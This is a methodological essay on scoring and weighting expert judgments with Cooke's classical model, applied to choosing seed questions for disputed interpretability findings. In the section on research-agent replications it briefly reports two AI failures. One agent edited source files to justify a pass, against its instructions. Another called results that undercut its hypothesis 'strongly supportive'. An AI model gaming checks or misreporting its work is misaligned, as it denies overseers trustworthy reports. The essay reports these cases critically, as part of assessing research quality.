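The information score rewards narrow ranges. To calculate it, the analyst first fixes a scale for each question, normally the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, plus 10% at each end. For percentages, 0 to 100 will do. The analyst then spreads each bin's probability evenly across the bin and compares the result with a flat distribution over the whole scale:

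information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Here r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the scale that the four bins cover. For the answer 30, 50, 70 they are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the score is 0.55. The answer 40, 50, 60 scores 1.15, so halving the range roughly doubles the score. The score also depends on how the probability is distributed within the range. In another of Hanea and Nane's examples, the answer 15, 17, 75 also scores 1.15, although its range is three times as wide, because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

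An expert's overall information score is the average over the seeds. The true values affect it only if they stretch the scale, so anyone can get a high score by giving very narrow ranges. The score also depends on the rest of the panel. If one expert gives an extremely wide range, the scale stretches and everyone else gets a higher information score, so analysts can't compare these scores between studies.

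The analyst uses a logarithmic scale for quantities that span several orders of magnitude, such as the number of neurons in a circuit, which might be 50 or 500,000. On a linear scale, an expert's answers of 50, 500 and 5,000 would look almost like a single point.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off, α:

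weight ∝ calibration × information if calibration ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

Suppose A typically answers with ranges like 30 to 70 and B with ranges like 40 to 60, which makes B about twice as informative. With no cut-off, A's product is 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46 and B's is 0.0001 × 1.15, or about 0.0001, so A gets 99.98% of the weight. B would have to be about 8,400 times as informative as A to get equal weight, but according to Cooke, information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three.

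Cooke designed the method so that calibration scores vary more widely than information scores. Otherwise, an expert could make up for bad calibration by sounding certain. The information score is meant to separate experts whose calibration is similar. If we add an expert C, who is as informative as B but has only three misses and a calibration score of 0.31, A gets 56% of the weight, C gets 44% and B gets about 0.01%.

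The formula's weakness is that it uses the exact calibration score, which ten seeds can't measure exactly. Hanea and Nane's two experts gave identical ranges, but four medians that happened to be right would make their calibration scores differ more than twofold, so their weights would probably differ a good deal too.

Cooke's theory requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't specify where to put it. Some analysts use 0.05 or 0.01. The usual choice is the cut-off that gives the weighted panel the best combined score on the seeds, an idea that Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits to the statistician Simon French. This typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight, and in 15 of the 45 panels reviewed by Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, a single expert got all of it. Willy Aspinall, who has run many volcano panels, prefers a cut-off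 so low that everyone keeps some weight. Cooke thinks this is not really consistent with the theory but concedes that it has worked well. Aspinall's version might suit interpretability better, since researchers from a rival school would probably not accept a result based only on the judgments of one person from Goodfire.

Experts with zero weight still affect the result because their answers help set the scales. In a study of melting ice sheets, two experts had all the weight. When Hanea and Nane removed an expert with zero weight, the panel's calibration score fell from 0.7 to 0.3.

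With the weights settled, the analyst averages the experts' distributions for each target question:

panel's distribution = w_A × A's distribution + w_B × B's distribution + w_C × C's distribution

The weights here add up to one. Suppose the target question is what percentage of a behaviour a disputed circuit accounts for. A answers 30, 50, 70 and C answers 60, 70, 80. A's distribution gives a 27.5% chance that the figure is above 60%, while C's gives 95%. The panel's probability is 0.56 × 27.5% + 0.44 × 95%, or about 57%. (B's weight is too small to matter.)

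When Cooke searched for the weights that gave the panel the best score on real data, those weights often had little to do with how well the individual experts had done. In a study of Dutch office rents, for example, the panel would have scored higher with portfolio managers 1 and 3 than with manager 1 alone. But manager 3's calibration score was 0.02 and manager 2's was 0.15, so the analyst would have had to give weight to manager 3 and none to manager 2, the better expert. The cut-off rules that out. If experts could gain or lose influence for reasons unrelated to their own answers, they would have an incentive to tilt those answers.

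A variant uses a separate set of weights for each question, based on how informative each expert was on that question. A specialist in sparse autoencoders could then give wide ranges on questions about circuits and count for less on them. This relies on experts recognizing the limits of their knowledge. Cooke and Goossens report that analysts normally keep a single set of weights unless the separate ones perform much better.

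### Yes/no claims

Most interpretability findings are yes/no claims, so an expert gives each one a single probability. To measure calibration, the analyst groups together the claims that received similar probabilities. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, use ten groups centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If a group centred on probability pᵢ contains nᵢ claims, and a share sᵢ of them are true, it contributes

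2nᵢ × [sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − sᵢ) ln((1 − sᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ))]

The analyst adds up the contributions and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom for each group. If an expert assigns 90% probability to each of ten claims and six are true, the total for that single group is 6.2 and the calibration score is about 0.013.

The Brier score is a simpler measure. For each claim, the analyst takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and squares it. The score is the average over all the claims, and lower is better. For the same expert it is

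(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33

Someone with no opinion who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. This expert's confidence led to a worse score than that, even though most of the claims were true.

The 0.33 has two parts. The first measures calibration. The expert said 90% when 60% of the claims were true, and the square of that gap is 0.09. The second, which statisticians call refinement, is the other 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4). It comes from giving true and false claims the same probability, and it falls only if the expert can tell them apart.

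Because the Brier score adds these parts together, it can rank experts very differently from the classical model. In his reply to the decision analyst Robert Clemen, Cooke imagines two weather forecasters who each give 1,000 probabilities of rain, 100 at each level from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. Cooke's figures convert to Brier scores of 0.168 for the first forecaster and 0.083 for the second, so the badly calibrated forecaster gets the better score. Cooke takes this as a reason not to weight experts by such scores.

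That conclusion seems too quick for interpretability. The second forecaster's numbers are wrong if taken literally, since it never rains after a "45%". But this forecaster always knows whether it will rain, and would still get a calibration score of practically zero. If a researcher gave 45% to a hundred findings that all proved false, and 55% to a hundred that all proved true, an analyst would do better to correct the numbers than to ignore the researcher.

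In a stronger example from Cooke, an expert says 50% for each of 100 coin tosses. The Brier score is the same whether 50 or all 100 land heads, because each toss scores 0.25 either way. Likewise, an expert who gave 50% to each of 100 findings would get the same Brier score whether all of them held up or only half did. But the calibration score would be much lower if all of them held up.

### Why yes/no seeds reveal less

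Ten seeds with numerical answers all test the same four probabilities, but an expert might give ten yes/no claims ten different probabilities, leaving one claim in each probability group. Hanea and Nane cite a rule of thumb that each group should have enough claims to expect at least four true ones and four false ones. That means 80 claims for the 5% group and 288 for all ten groups, and few researchers would assess that many.

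A single yes/no answer also provides less evidence about calibration than a numerical answer. The expert in the earlier example gives 90% ranges that contain the truth only 70% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the same overconfidence means that claims this expert puts at 90% are true 79% of the time, and claims put at 60% are true 56% of the time. The gap between 60% and 56% is very hard to detect. Measured by the average amount each seed adds to the statistic, a numerical question provides roughly three times as much evidence about this expert as a claim put at 90%, and more than fifty times as much as a claim put at 60%.

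Hanea and Nane proposed an alternative score meant to work with fewer claims. It compares the total number of true claims with the number the expert's probabilities imply, using the exact distribution of that total instead of the chi-squared approximation. But errors in opposite directions cancel out. An expert who gave 95% to ten false claims and 5% to ten true ones would be wrong about every claim but score almost perfectly, because those probabilities imply ten true claims in total, which matches the actual number.

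When a claim rests on a number, the organiser should therefore ask experts to estimate that number. One test of Cammarata's 90% figure was whether raters would find a single job for at least 340 of 400 neuron poles. It would be better to ask how many of the 400 will pass. An expert who answers 300, 350 and 380 has also given a probability for the original question: 340 is four fifths of the way from 300 to 350, so the chance of falling short is 5% + 0.8 × 45% = 41%, and the chance of reaching 340 is 59%. The same three numbers give a probability for any other threshold, which helps if people later dispute 340.

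Some claims have no such number, and "this explanation is correct" is probably one of them. Hanea and Nane advise against scoring experts on numerical seeds and then applying the weights to their yes/no credences, because they see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to the other. Excalibur, the program most analysts have used for the classical model, does not handle yes/no questions, and the method has had only a couple of real applications to them.

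### Does the method reward honesty?

Experts who know how they will be scored may adjust their answers to get a better score. A scoring rule is proper if experts can't improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always worsens it.

The Brier score is strictly proper. If an expert believes a claim with probability q but states r, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The expert can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if r equals q, so stating q gives the best (lowest) expected score. An expert who believes 70% expects 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%. Without the squaring, the score would reward exaggeration, because if the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, the same expert would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

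The classical model offers no such guarantee for single questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a positive incentive to be honest about each one, and Calleo lists the calibration score's failure to be proper among the critics' main complaints. An extreme case is someone who knows nothing about neural networks but is sure that ten true percentages all lie between 3 and 97. This person answers four questions with 1, 98, 99, which puts the true value in the second bin, and four with 1, 2, 99, which puts it in the third. Of the remaining two questions, one gets 97, 98, 99 and the other gets 1, 2, 3, so both answers miss. The counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so the calibration score is 0.83, the same as A's. The information score is about 1.9, because packing probability into narrow bins raises it even when the true value is somewhere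 else. In a panel with A, this person would get 77% of the weight.

Cooke's reply is that the combined score, with its cut-off, is strictly proper in the long run for a set of questions taken together. Cooke and Goossens explain this by imagining an expert who has answered many questions and then learns how the scoring works. If the expert could now revise the quantiles to maximise expected weight, the best choice would be quantiles that match the expert's real beliefs. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the proof. As the number of seeds grows, an honest expert's expected calibration score is about a half, while the expected score of someone who states different probabilities shrinks towards zero. The information score multiplies this by a bounded factor, so with enough seeds it can't make up the difference.

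The proof assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent and gives the four bins the same probabilities each time. The ignoramus breaks the second condition by knowing for each question which bin will contain the true value. So the theorem is correct, but it doesn't resolve Clemen's question about single answers.

Ten seeds are also too few to count as the long run. Suppose A's beliefs are normally distributed and A's honest answers look like 30, 50, 70. If A narrowed them all to about 34, 50, 66, the ranges would contain the truth 80% of the time instead of 90%. Over ten seeds, the expected calibration score would fall by about a fifth, but the information score would rise by nearly 40%, and the expected product of the two would rise by roughly a tenth. An expert who understood the formula would therefore have a mild incentive to give overconfident ranges, which the method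 is supposed to penalise.

The best protection against the crude trick is to have someone read the answers. Cooke and Goossens want individual answers and scores published so that reviewers can check them, and they always record the experts' reasoning. An expert would struggle to explain a median of 98% for a component that plainly does very little. Mild narrowing is much harder to spot, and the organiser can best discourage it by using more seeds.

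## Which seed questions would test an interpretability expert?

The classical model works only if the seed questions require the same skill as the target questions. Otherwise, an organiser could apply every formula correctly and still give most of the weight to someone who is good at answering irrelevant seed questions.

### What makes a good seed

Almanac questions, which test general knowledge such as the length of the Danube, would be the easiest seeds to write, but they can miss differences in how well people answer questions from their own field. In *Calibration and Information in Expert Resolution* (1988), Cooke, Mendel and Thijs compared experienced and inexperienced people from the same field. The two groups did about equally well on questions from outside the field, but the experienced group did much better on questions from inside it. This was one early study, but analysts who use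 the classical model have drawn seeds from the experts' own field ever since.

Interpretability is small, but it may contain several fields in this sense. A question about neurons in an image model could be close to an almanac question for someone who trains probes on language models. Hanea and Nane recommend balancing the seed questions across sub-disciplines, or using separate panels if resources allow. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects.

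Seeds should also have the same format as the targets. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts gave ranges for single quantities and also judged how strongly those quantities depended on each other. Experts who were better at one task tended to be worse at the other. So if a target is the percentage of a behaviour that a circuit accounts for, the seeds should be percentages of that kind.

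Small counts make bad seed questions, even when they are the natural thing to ask about. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert is asked how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased, and their best guess is one. The only lower whole number is zero, so their 5% quantile has to be zero, which implies a 5% chance that fewer than zero reefs become diseased. A question about how many of a circuit's four attention heads (components that move information between words) are necessary has the same problem. Asking for a percentage measured over hundreds of prompts avoids it.

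A seed question needs a firm answer, which in interpretability mostly means fixing the settings in advance, since the circuits in Mahale's study changed when the settings did. The panel must not know the answer or be able to recall it with some effort. A good seed question also makes experts weigh several uncertainties at once, as the target questions do. For example, to predict what happens when a researcher switches off an attention head, an expert has to consider how much the head normally contributes and how far other heads will compensate.

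Cooke and Goossens suggest a test of whether seeds are relevant. Suppose one expert does very well on them and another gives confident answers that are far off. If the person who commissioned the study would still want both experts to have the same influence on the targets, the seeds are not relevant. If nobody can find better ones, Cooke and Goossens advise giving up on performance weights and settling for a survey of opinion in the field, or for equal representation of the rival camps.

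### Where the answers could come from

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by whether the answer is a future or an existing result, and by whether it comes from the same subject as the target questions. Future results in the same subject are best. Existing results from a neighbouring subject are a "last resort", and most studies use something in between.

Results due within months make the best seed questions by this standard, because nobody on the panel can know them yet. Hanea and Nane imagine a panel that meets in November to estimate vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is the labelling study of Qwen3-32B's neurons that inneratom-ai has announced. But an organiser needs fifteen or more such results at about the same time, and researchers seldom announce what they will measure, how and by when. Some also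 publish late or never publish dull results, so the seeds that resolve on time would probably include too many striking results.

Unpublished measurements are available immediately. Most labs must have results that never made it into a paper, and these could be used as seed questions, just as confidential reports of salmonella outbreaks can be used for a panel on salmonella. But the people who know the results work at the lab that produced them, and in such a small field they may be the people an organiser wants on the panel. Anyone who helps write the seed questions also has to stay off the panel, and Hanea and Nane want a couple of specialists to help.

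An organiser can also create new answers by repeating a published experiment on a model or a set of prompts that nobody has tried. These seeds closely resemble the targets, since a target is often whether a finding would survive such a repeat. However, they cost more, and a panel member with a graphics card can run the experiment the evening before, which isn't possible with seeds about volcanoes. Hanea and Nane already want experts to answer seeds about existing results with a facilitator present, even if only by video call, and this seems essential for interpretability.

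Some networks have a known mechanism because somebody built them that way. DeepMind's Tracr, released in 2023, compiles a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because the true circuit is known, such networks can supply seed questions about whether an explanation is correct, which no other source does well. The organiser could show experts patching results from a compiled network, along with a proposed circuit, and ask what percentage of the proposed connections belong to the program.

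Compiled networks are flawed because they are unnaturally tidy. InterpBench (2024) partly fixes this by training small networks in a more ordinary way while forcing their parts to keep to assigned roles. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) adds real language models and scores methods on how well they locate circuits and variables. Those scores are firm numbers and would make reasonable seed questions about methods. But nobody knows the full mechanism of the real models, so a high score doesn't prove that a circuit is right.

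Published numbers are the easiest seed answers to get, but they are also the worst. Many specialists will remember that the standard circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, so giving 25, 26 and 27 as low, middle and high estimates shows only a good memory. Obscure numbers from appendices are harder to recall, but papers mostly report interventions that had the intended effect. An expert who assumes that every intervention has a large effect would look well calibrated on such seeds but judge disputed findings poorly. An organiser who has to use published numbers should pick papers at random and include their control experiments, which often show almost no effect.

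### Replications by research agents

AI agents could run twenty new experiments in days, while a team could take months to run them by hand. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how far to trust the agents.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a set of agents that repeats interpretability work from its plan and code without seeing the original report. They applied it to 30 projects: ten in which another agent had tried to replicate a known finding, ten in which another agent had explored an open question, and ten repositories by human researchers. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence problem, such as a conclusion that went beyond the results or a missing measure of uncertainty.

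A project failed if it missed any item on a checklist in any of three runs, and the items included needlessly repeated code, so the 90% is not the share of findings that were wrong. But some of the failures would have made a finding unusable as a seed question. One project's report gave 0.66 for a correlation that measured how good a circuit was, but the rerun gave 0.72, because the first agent had used only 20 examples without saying so. An expert whose 95% quantile was 0.70 would have been scored as right using the first figure and wrong using the second.

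In another project, an agent searching for the Mary-and-John circuit concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Its circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so it slightly favoured the wrong one. An organiser should therefore use the number from the run and ignore the agent's opinion of it.

Somebody also has to check the runs. Human reviewers found 87 problems in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and found another 51 that the reviewers had missed. The comparison is rough, because the reviewers were three of the paper's authors and only one looked at each project. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, against its instructions.

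Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, set their agents a harder task, which was to design their own experiments given the central claim of each of 16 recent papers, without the paper or its code. This comes closer to testing whether a finding survives other analysis choices, whereas MechEvalAgent mostly tests whether it reproduces. Human experts scored the quality of the system's work between 83% and 92% for use of data, design, execution and analysis, but only 67% for papers on safety. These scores don't measure the share of claims that held up.

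Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, got lower marks on the same papers. One experiment required a particular method of steering (pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction), but Claude Code used a different one, so the resulting number would have given a definite answer to a different question from the one intended.

The organiser could sensibly have agents run each experiment three times, keep the experiments whose results agree to within 5%, the tolerance Bai and colleagues used, and then have a person check the code. Their reviewers needed about an hour for each replication project, so checking twenty seeds would take roughly twenty hours, plus the time spent on experiments that the organiser discards. However, this filter removes the experiments whose results vary, and those may be the ones that separate good experts from mediocre ones.

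### Easy seeds and hard targets

Whatever its source, a seed question usually has a firm answer because it is simpler than the claims people argue about. Two researchers can agree on how far accuracy falls when they switch off an attention head and still disagree about what the head does. Someone might therefore be excellent at predicting the fall in accuracy but have poor judgement about the head's function.

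Toxicology has a similar gap. Cooke and Goossens give the example of a substance's toxicity, which researchers measure in other species but not in humans. A question about rats can be a fair seed for a panel on humans, since the experts have to extrapolate from incomplete evidence in both cases. Compiled networks could serve the same purpose in interpretability. But interpretability researchers don't agree on what would show that an explanation is correct, whereas toxicologists agree on what they would measure in humans if they could.

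The 1988 experiment showed that skill in general knowledge didn't carry over to a technical field. It didn't show whether skill on simple questions in a field carries over to difficult ones, so it doesn't help much for choosing seed questions.

Organisers could test whether skill on seed questions carries over to disputed findings. They could give a panel fifteen seeds with immediate answers and fifteen disputed findings that an independent team would then spend six months trying to settle, and check whether the experts who score well on the seeds also score well on the findings. One panel would be too small to show this. With 12 experts, the correlation between the two sets of scores would have to reach 0.58 to be statistically significant. Scores from fifteen questions are also noisy. If the true correlation is 0.6 but luck accounts for half the variation in each set of scores, the observed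 correlation will be about 0.3, and organisers would need about 85 experts for an 80% chance of detecting it. Panels usually have about ten members, so organisers would have to pool eight or nine panels.

A quicker check, using only the seeds, is to sort them by difficulty, for instance by how much the results varied between runs, and see whether experts' scores on the easy half predict their scores on the hard half. A failure would be a strong warning against using seed scores to weight experts on the targets, though a success would be only weak evidence in favour. Until somebody has done one of these tests, it would be safest to use performance weights only for targets that resemble the seeds, such as whether a finding would hold in another model, and to weight experts equally on whether an explanation is correct.

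### How many seeds

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, and the 45 published studies that Calleo reanalysed used a median of ten. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15, provided the workshop lasts a day or more and has no more than 35 target questions, though they say this advice comes from practice rather than research.

Even 15 seed questions is not many, and a test with ten usually fails to detect an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. Calleo simulated a very similar expert with 30 independent seed questions and got a calibration score below 0.05 in 65% of cases. Few researchers will answer 30 seed questions before they reach the ones that interest them, so 20 may be a realistic compromise.

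More seeds don't always make a panel's result more stable. *Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, removed individual seeds from 49 studies and measured how much the panel's calibration score changed. Panels with more seeds were more robust under some weighting schemes, but there was no clear trend under others.

### Why twenty seeds can be worth seven

The formulas also assume that the seeds are independent. Suppose all twenty concern GPT-2 small, and the model compensates for damage better than anyone expected. The experts will then overestimate the effect of every ablation. The calibration score will count these as many separate mistakes, even though they all come from one wrong belief about the model.

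Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts whose seeds shared an influence of this kind. A sound test would give about 5% of them a score below 0.05. When the dependence was strong, the classical score fell below 0.05 for 14% of them with ten seeds, 25% with 20 and 68% with 100. Adding seeds increased the error because the formula treats each one as independent evidence.

Real seed sets have the same weakness. Calleo examined three studies whose seeds were mostly about the same kinds of quantity in different regions and periods. The 21 seeds on political violence carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. The 18 on terrorism and conflict were equivalent to about 13, and the 20 on oil and economic growth to about 11. These estimates depend on how far the analyst assumes the shared influence extends. Other reasonable assumptions gave 8 to 15 for the political violence seeds.

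The correction uses a number called the design effect, which is the actual number of seeds divided by the effective number. In its simplest form, the analyst divides the test statistic by it:

corrected calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s;p) ÷ design effect)

Excalibur already has a setting that does this, but analysts had no principled way to choose its value. The choice can matter a good deal. When Calleo recomputed the 45 published studies with a design effect of 2, more than 5% of the weight shifted in 44% of them. A more elaborate, simulation-based version of the correction reduced the 68% to 9%.

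For seeds about several models, Calleo's formula takes a simple form if an expert's errors are correlated within each model but not between models. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, it is roughly

design effect = 1 + 0.105 × (average number of other seeds about the same model)

If all twenty seeds concern GPT-2 small, each has 19 others about the same model, so the design effect is 3.0 and the set is worth about seven independent seeds:

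| Twenty seeds spread evenly over | Design effect | Effective number of seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model | 3.0 | 7 |
| 2 models | 1.9 | 10 |
| 5 models | 1.3 | 15 |
| 10 models | 1.1 | 18 |

Writing more questions about GPT-2 small would hardly help. A hundred of them would give about as much information as nine independent seed questions, and no matter how many were added, they would always give less than ten would.

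An expert answering the twenty GPT-2 seeds might give ranges that are too high six times and never too low, so that the counts in the four bins are 6, 9, 5 and 0. The ordinary calibration score would be 0.0014, which would normally leave this expert with almost no influence. The corrected score would be a respectable 0.16.

But the organiser can't work out the 0.3 from the experts' answers. Calleo points out that an influence that affects every seed equally looks exactly like a bias in the expert. If an expert's estimates of ablation effects are consistently too high, GPT-2 small may be unusual, or the expert may always overestimate these effects. Seeds about other models would help to distinguish these explanations, whereas the correction only makes the score more lenient. In Calleo's simulations, panels with corrected weights predicted new quantities about as well as panels with ordinary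 weights, or slightly worse. The correction can protect good experts from an unfair score, but it can't supply the information that a narrow seed set lacks.

Seeds that share a method have the same problem. If a standard way of corrupting prompts exaggerates patching scores, it will do so in every model. Calleo recommends recording each seed's region, period and quantity from the start. For interpretability, the equivalents would be the model, the method and the team that produced the result.

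### Ten sample seeds

The seed questions below are examples. Each would also need to specify the exact model weights, prompts and settings. Four have published answers, which makes them useless for a real panel but shows what an answer to a seed question looks like.

| Question | Model | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers 86% of questions about another person's beliefs correctly. What percentage does it get right with head 1 in layer 4 switched off? | Pythia-1B | Ablation | 34%, from Wang and colleagues |
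| Generated DNA codes for proteins with 43.8% α-helix, a common coiled shape. What is the percentage after researchers activate a feature for α-helices? | Evo2-7B, a DNA model | Steering with a sparse autoencoder | 56.6%, from Wang and colleagues |
| An agent's circuit for the Mary-and-John task runs alone. What percentage of the model's preference for the right name remains? | As in the agent's code | Circuit search | −4.2%, from Bai and colleagues |
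| An agent proposes a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions. Switching it off has how many times the effect of switching off random components? | As in the agent's code | Ablation | 0.73, from Bai and colleagues |
| What percentage of the 50 connections that EAP-IG ranks highest belong to the built-in circuit? | An InterpBench network | Circuit search | Known once someone runs it |
| A probe learns to predict refusals from English prompts. How accurate is it on Swahili prompts? | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Probe | New measurement |
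| Two sparse autoencoders start from different random weights. What percentage of the first one's features have a close match in the second? | Gemma 3 4B | Sparse autoencoder | New measurement |
| Raters see the images that most activate each of 200 neurons. For what percentage of the neurons do they report a clear theme? | ResNet-50, an image model, with random weights | Human rating | New measurement |
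| Of 500 random combinations of settings from Mahale's list that yield a circuit, what percentage place the Mary-and-John behaviour in the early layers? | GPT-2 medium | Repeated circuit search | New measurement |
| What percentage of neuron poles will inneratom-ai's labelling study find to have one main job? | Qwen3-32B | Labelling | Due when the study appears |

The third and fourth questions are about findings that failed. The agent's circuit for the Mary-and-John task didn't do the task, and the one for unanswerable questions mattered less than random components. Experts who assume that a proposed circuit must do something would get both questions wrong. Experts who forget that the percentage can be negative would also get the third wrong. The analyst needs a scale that allows negative values, because one from 0 to 100 would exclude the correct answer. The ResNet-50 question is a dead-salmon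 test, so any themes the raters report come from the network's architecture, the images or the raters themselves.

A real panel could use the belief question with another model, such as one from the OLMo family, where Wang and colleagues found similar heads. Even a clear published number may need a rerun before it can become a seed. Wang and colleagues also report that a model trained only on safe laboratory advice, written by a model with unsafe habits, gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, up from 20.3%. But they call the unsafe model Qwen3.5-9B in the main text and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix, so an organiser would have to find out which is right before asking anyone to predict the result.

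## What biases distort experts' probabilities, and what reduces them?

Most experts do badly when analysts test them with seed questions, usually because the truth falls outside their ranges far more often than they expect. Psychologists have identified several causes, including misleading starting numbers and pressure from colleagues. Good procedures can reduce some of these biases, but they work much less well when the expert has a stake in the answer.

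### How overconfident experts are

*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 professional studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Of the 320 experts, 233 had a calibration score below 0.05, which a well-calibrated expert rarely gets. About a third scored below 0.0001. On ten seed questions, an expert whose 90% ranges missed seven of the true values would score roughly 0.0001. Some of the 233 may have been biased in one direction rather than overconfident.

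Experts on the same panel can score very differently. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, the scores of nine well-qualified specialists ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Across 33 panels, the best expert's score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, according to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017).

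Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, used a simpler measure, the share of ranges that contain the truth. They asked Australian defence personnel to predict losses of an aircraft that Australia had never flown, and scored them on 14 seed questions. The median expert's 90% ranges contained the true value for five of the 14, or 36%. This figure comes from only nine of the 20 people who finished the exercise, because the organisers excluded eleven who had looked up or already knew at least one answer.

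*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found much milder overconfidence among 76 people who predicted conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish density. The median participant's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time. Overconfidence differed even though the aircraft study used the same question format, so an organiser can't assume a standard amount and widen everyone's ranges to match. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted how well people did in either study.

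### Where the errors come from

Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting too little. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

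In interpretability, the anchor is usually a published figure. For example, even sceptics who have read Cammarata's "roughly 90%" may start from that figure and adjust down. An expert's own best guess can also act as an anchor. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* suggests that this explains part of experts' overconfidence, since someone who starts from a best guess of 50 may not move far enough from it in either direction.

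Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) read people lists of 39 names in which one sex was more famous but slightly outnumbered. Of the 99 people who judged whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. An interpretability researcher asked how often proposed circuits hold up will probably think first of the widely cited circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Failed searches that nobody wrote up are much harder to recall. A recent, widely discussed failure could instead make people too sceptical for a few months.

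People who neglect base rates judge a case by the evidence about it and forget how common such cases are. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly gives 5% of healthy people a positive result. The answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people about one is ill and about 50 healthy people test positive. Eleven of the 60 got it right, and 27 said 95%.

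Experts can easily make the same mistake with a patching test. Suppose 90% of correct explanations pass the test, and so do 20% of wrong ones. If 10 of every 100 proposed explanations are correct, 9 correct ones and 18 wrong ones will pass, so an explanation that passes has about a 33% chance of being correct. If half of all proposed explanations are correct, the chance is about 82%. An expert who thinks only about the test might say 90% in both cases.

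Nobody knows the real share of correct explanations, so an organiser can't supply it. But the organiser can ask experts to write down the share they are assuming before they judge a particular finding, which at least lets colleagues question it. Using counts instead of percentages also helps. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) did this with similar problems, the proportion of correct solutions rose from 16% to 46%.

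Confirmation bias affects both what people look for and how they judge what they find. Peter Wason (1960) told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and let them test other sets of three until they thought they knew the rule. It was any three increasing numbers. Students who suspected "even numbers that go up by two" tended to try sets like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules and so couldn't show that their guess was wrong. Only six found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

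Researchers do much the same when they decide that a neuron detects ships and then check by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. More passages about ships will make them more confident, but only passages about something else, such as steam engines, could show that the description is too narrow.

Michael Mahoney (1977) found confirmation bias in peer review. He sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper with the same methods but different results. Reviewers rated the methods 4.2 out of 6 on average when the results supported their presumed views, and 2.4 when the results contradicted them. A researcher who has built a career on sparse autoencoders may likewise find more flaws in an ablation study that favours neurons than in one with the same methods that favours sparse autoencoders.

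Group pressure can make people give answers they would rarely give alone. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, 123 students compared the lengths of lines after several actors all gave the same wrong answer aloud. About 37% of the students' answers followed the actors, whereas people who answered alone made almost no mistakes. When one actor gave the right answer, errors fell by about three quarters. The pressure may be stronger when experts discuss interpretability claims, because these are much harder to judge than lines and a junior researcher may later need a job or a reference from the person who speaks first.

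A group can mislead its members without pressuring them. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students estimate the same facts several times. Students who saw each other's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's average didn't become more accurate.

### When the expert wants a particular answer

Most of these errors are cognitive biases, which can affect experts who have nothing to gain. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson et al., 2024) distinguishes them from motivational biases, which arise when an expert is invested in an outcome. It classes confirmation bias as motivational because people also tend to favour evidence for what they would like to be true.

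The people who know a method best are often those who developed it. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, asked three consultants how well a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease would perform. All three had helped to develop or study the test, and two had helped to write the grant application for its trial. The seed questions covered the disease and existing methods of diagnosis. They couldn't cover the new test because the experts had helped to collect all the data on it. A good score would therefore show that an expert understood the disease, but not that the expert judged the new test fairly.

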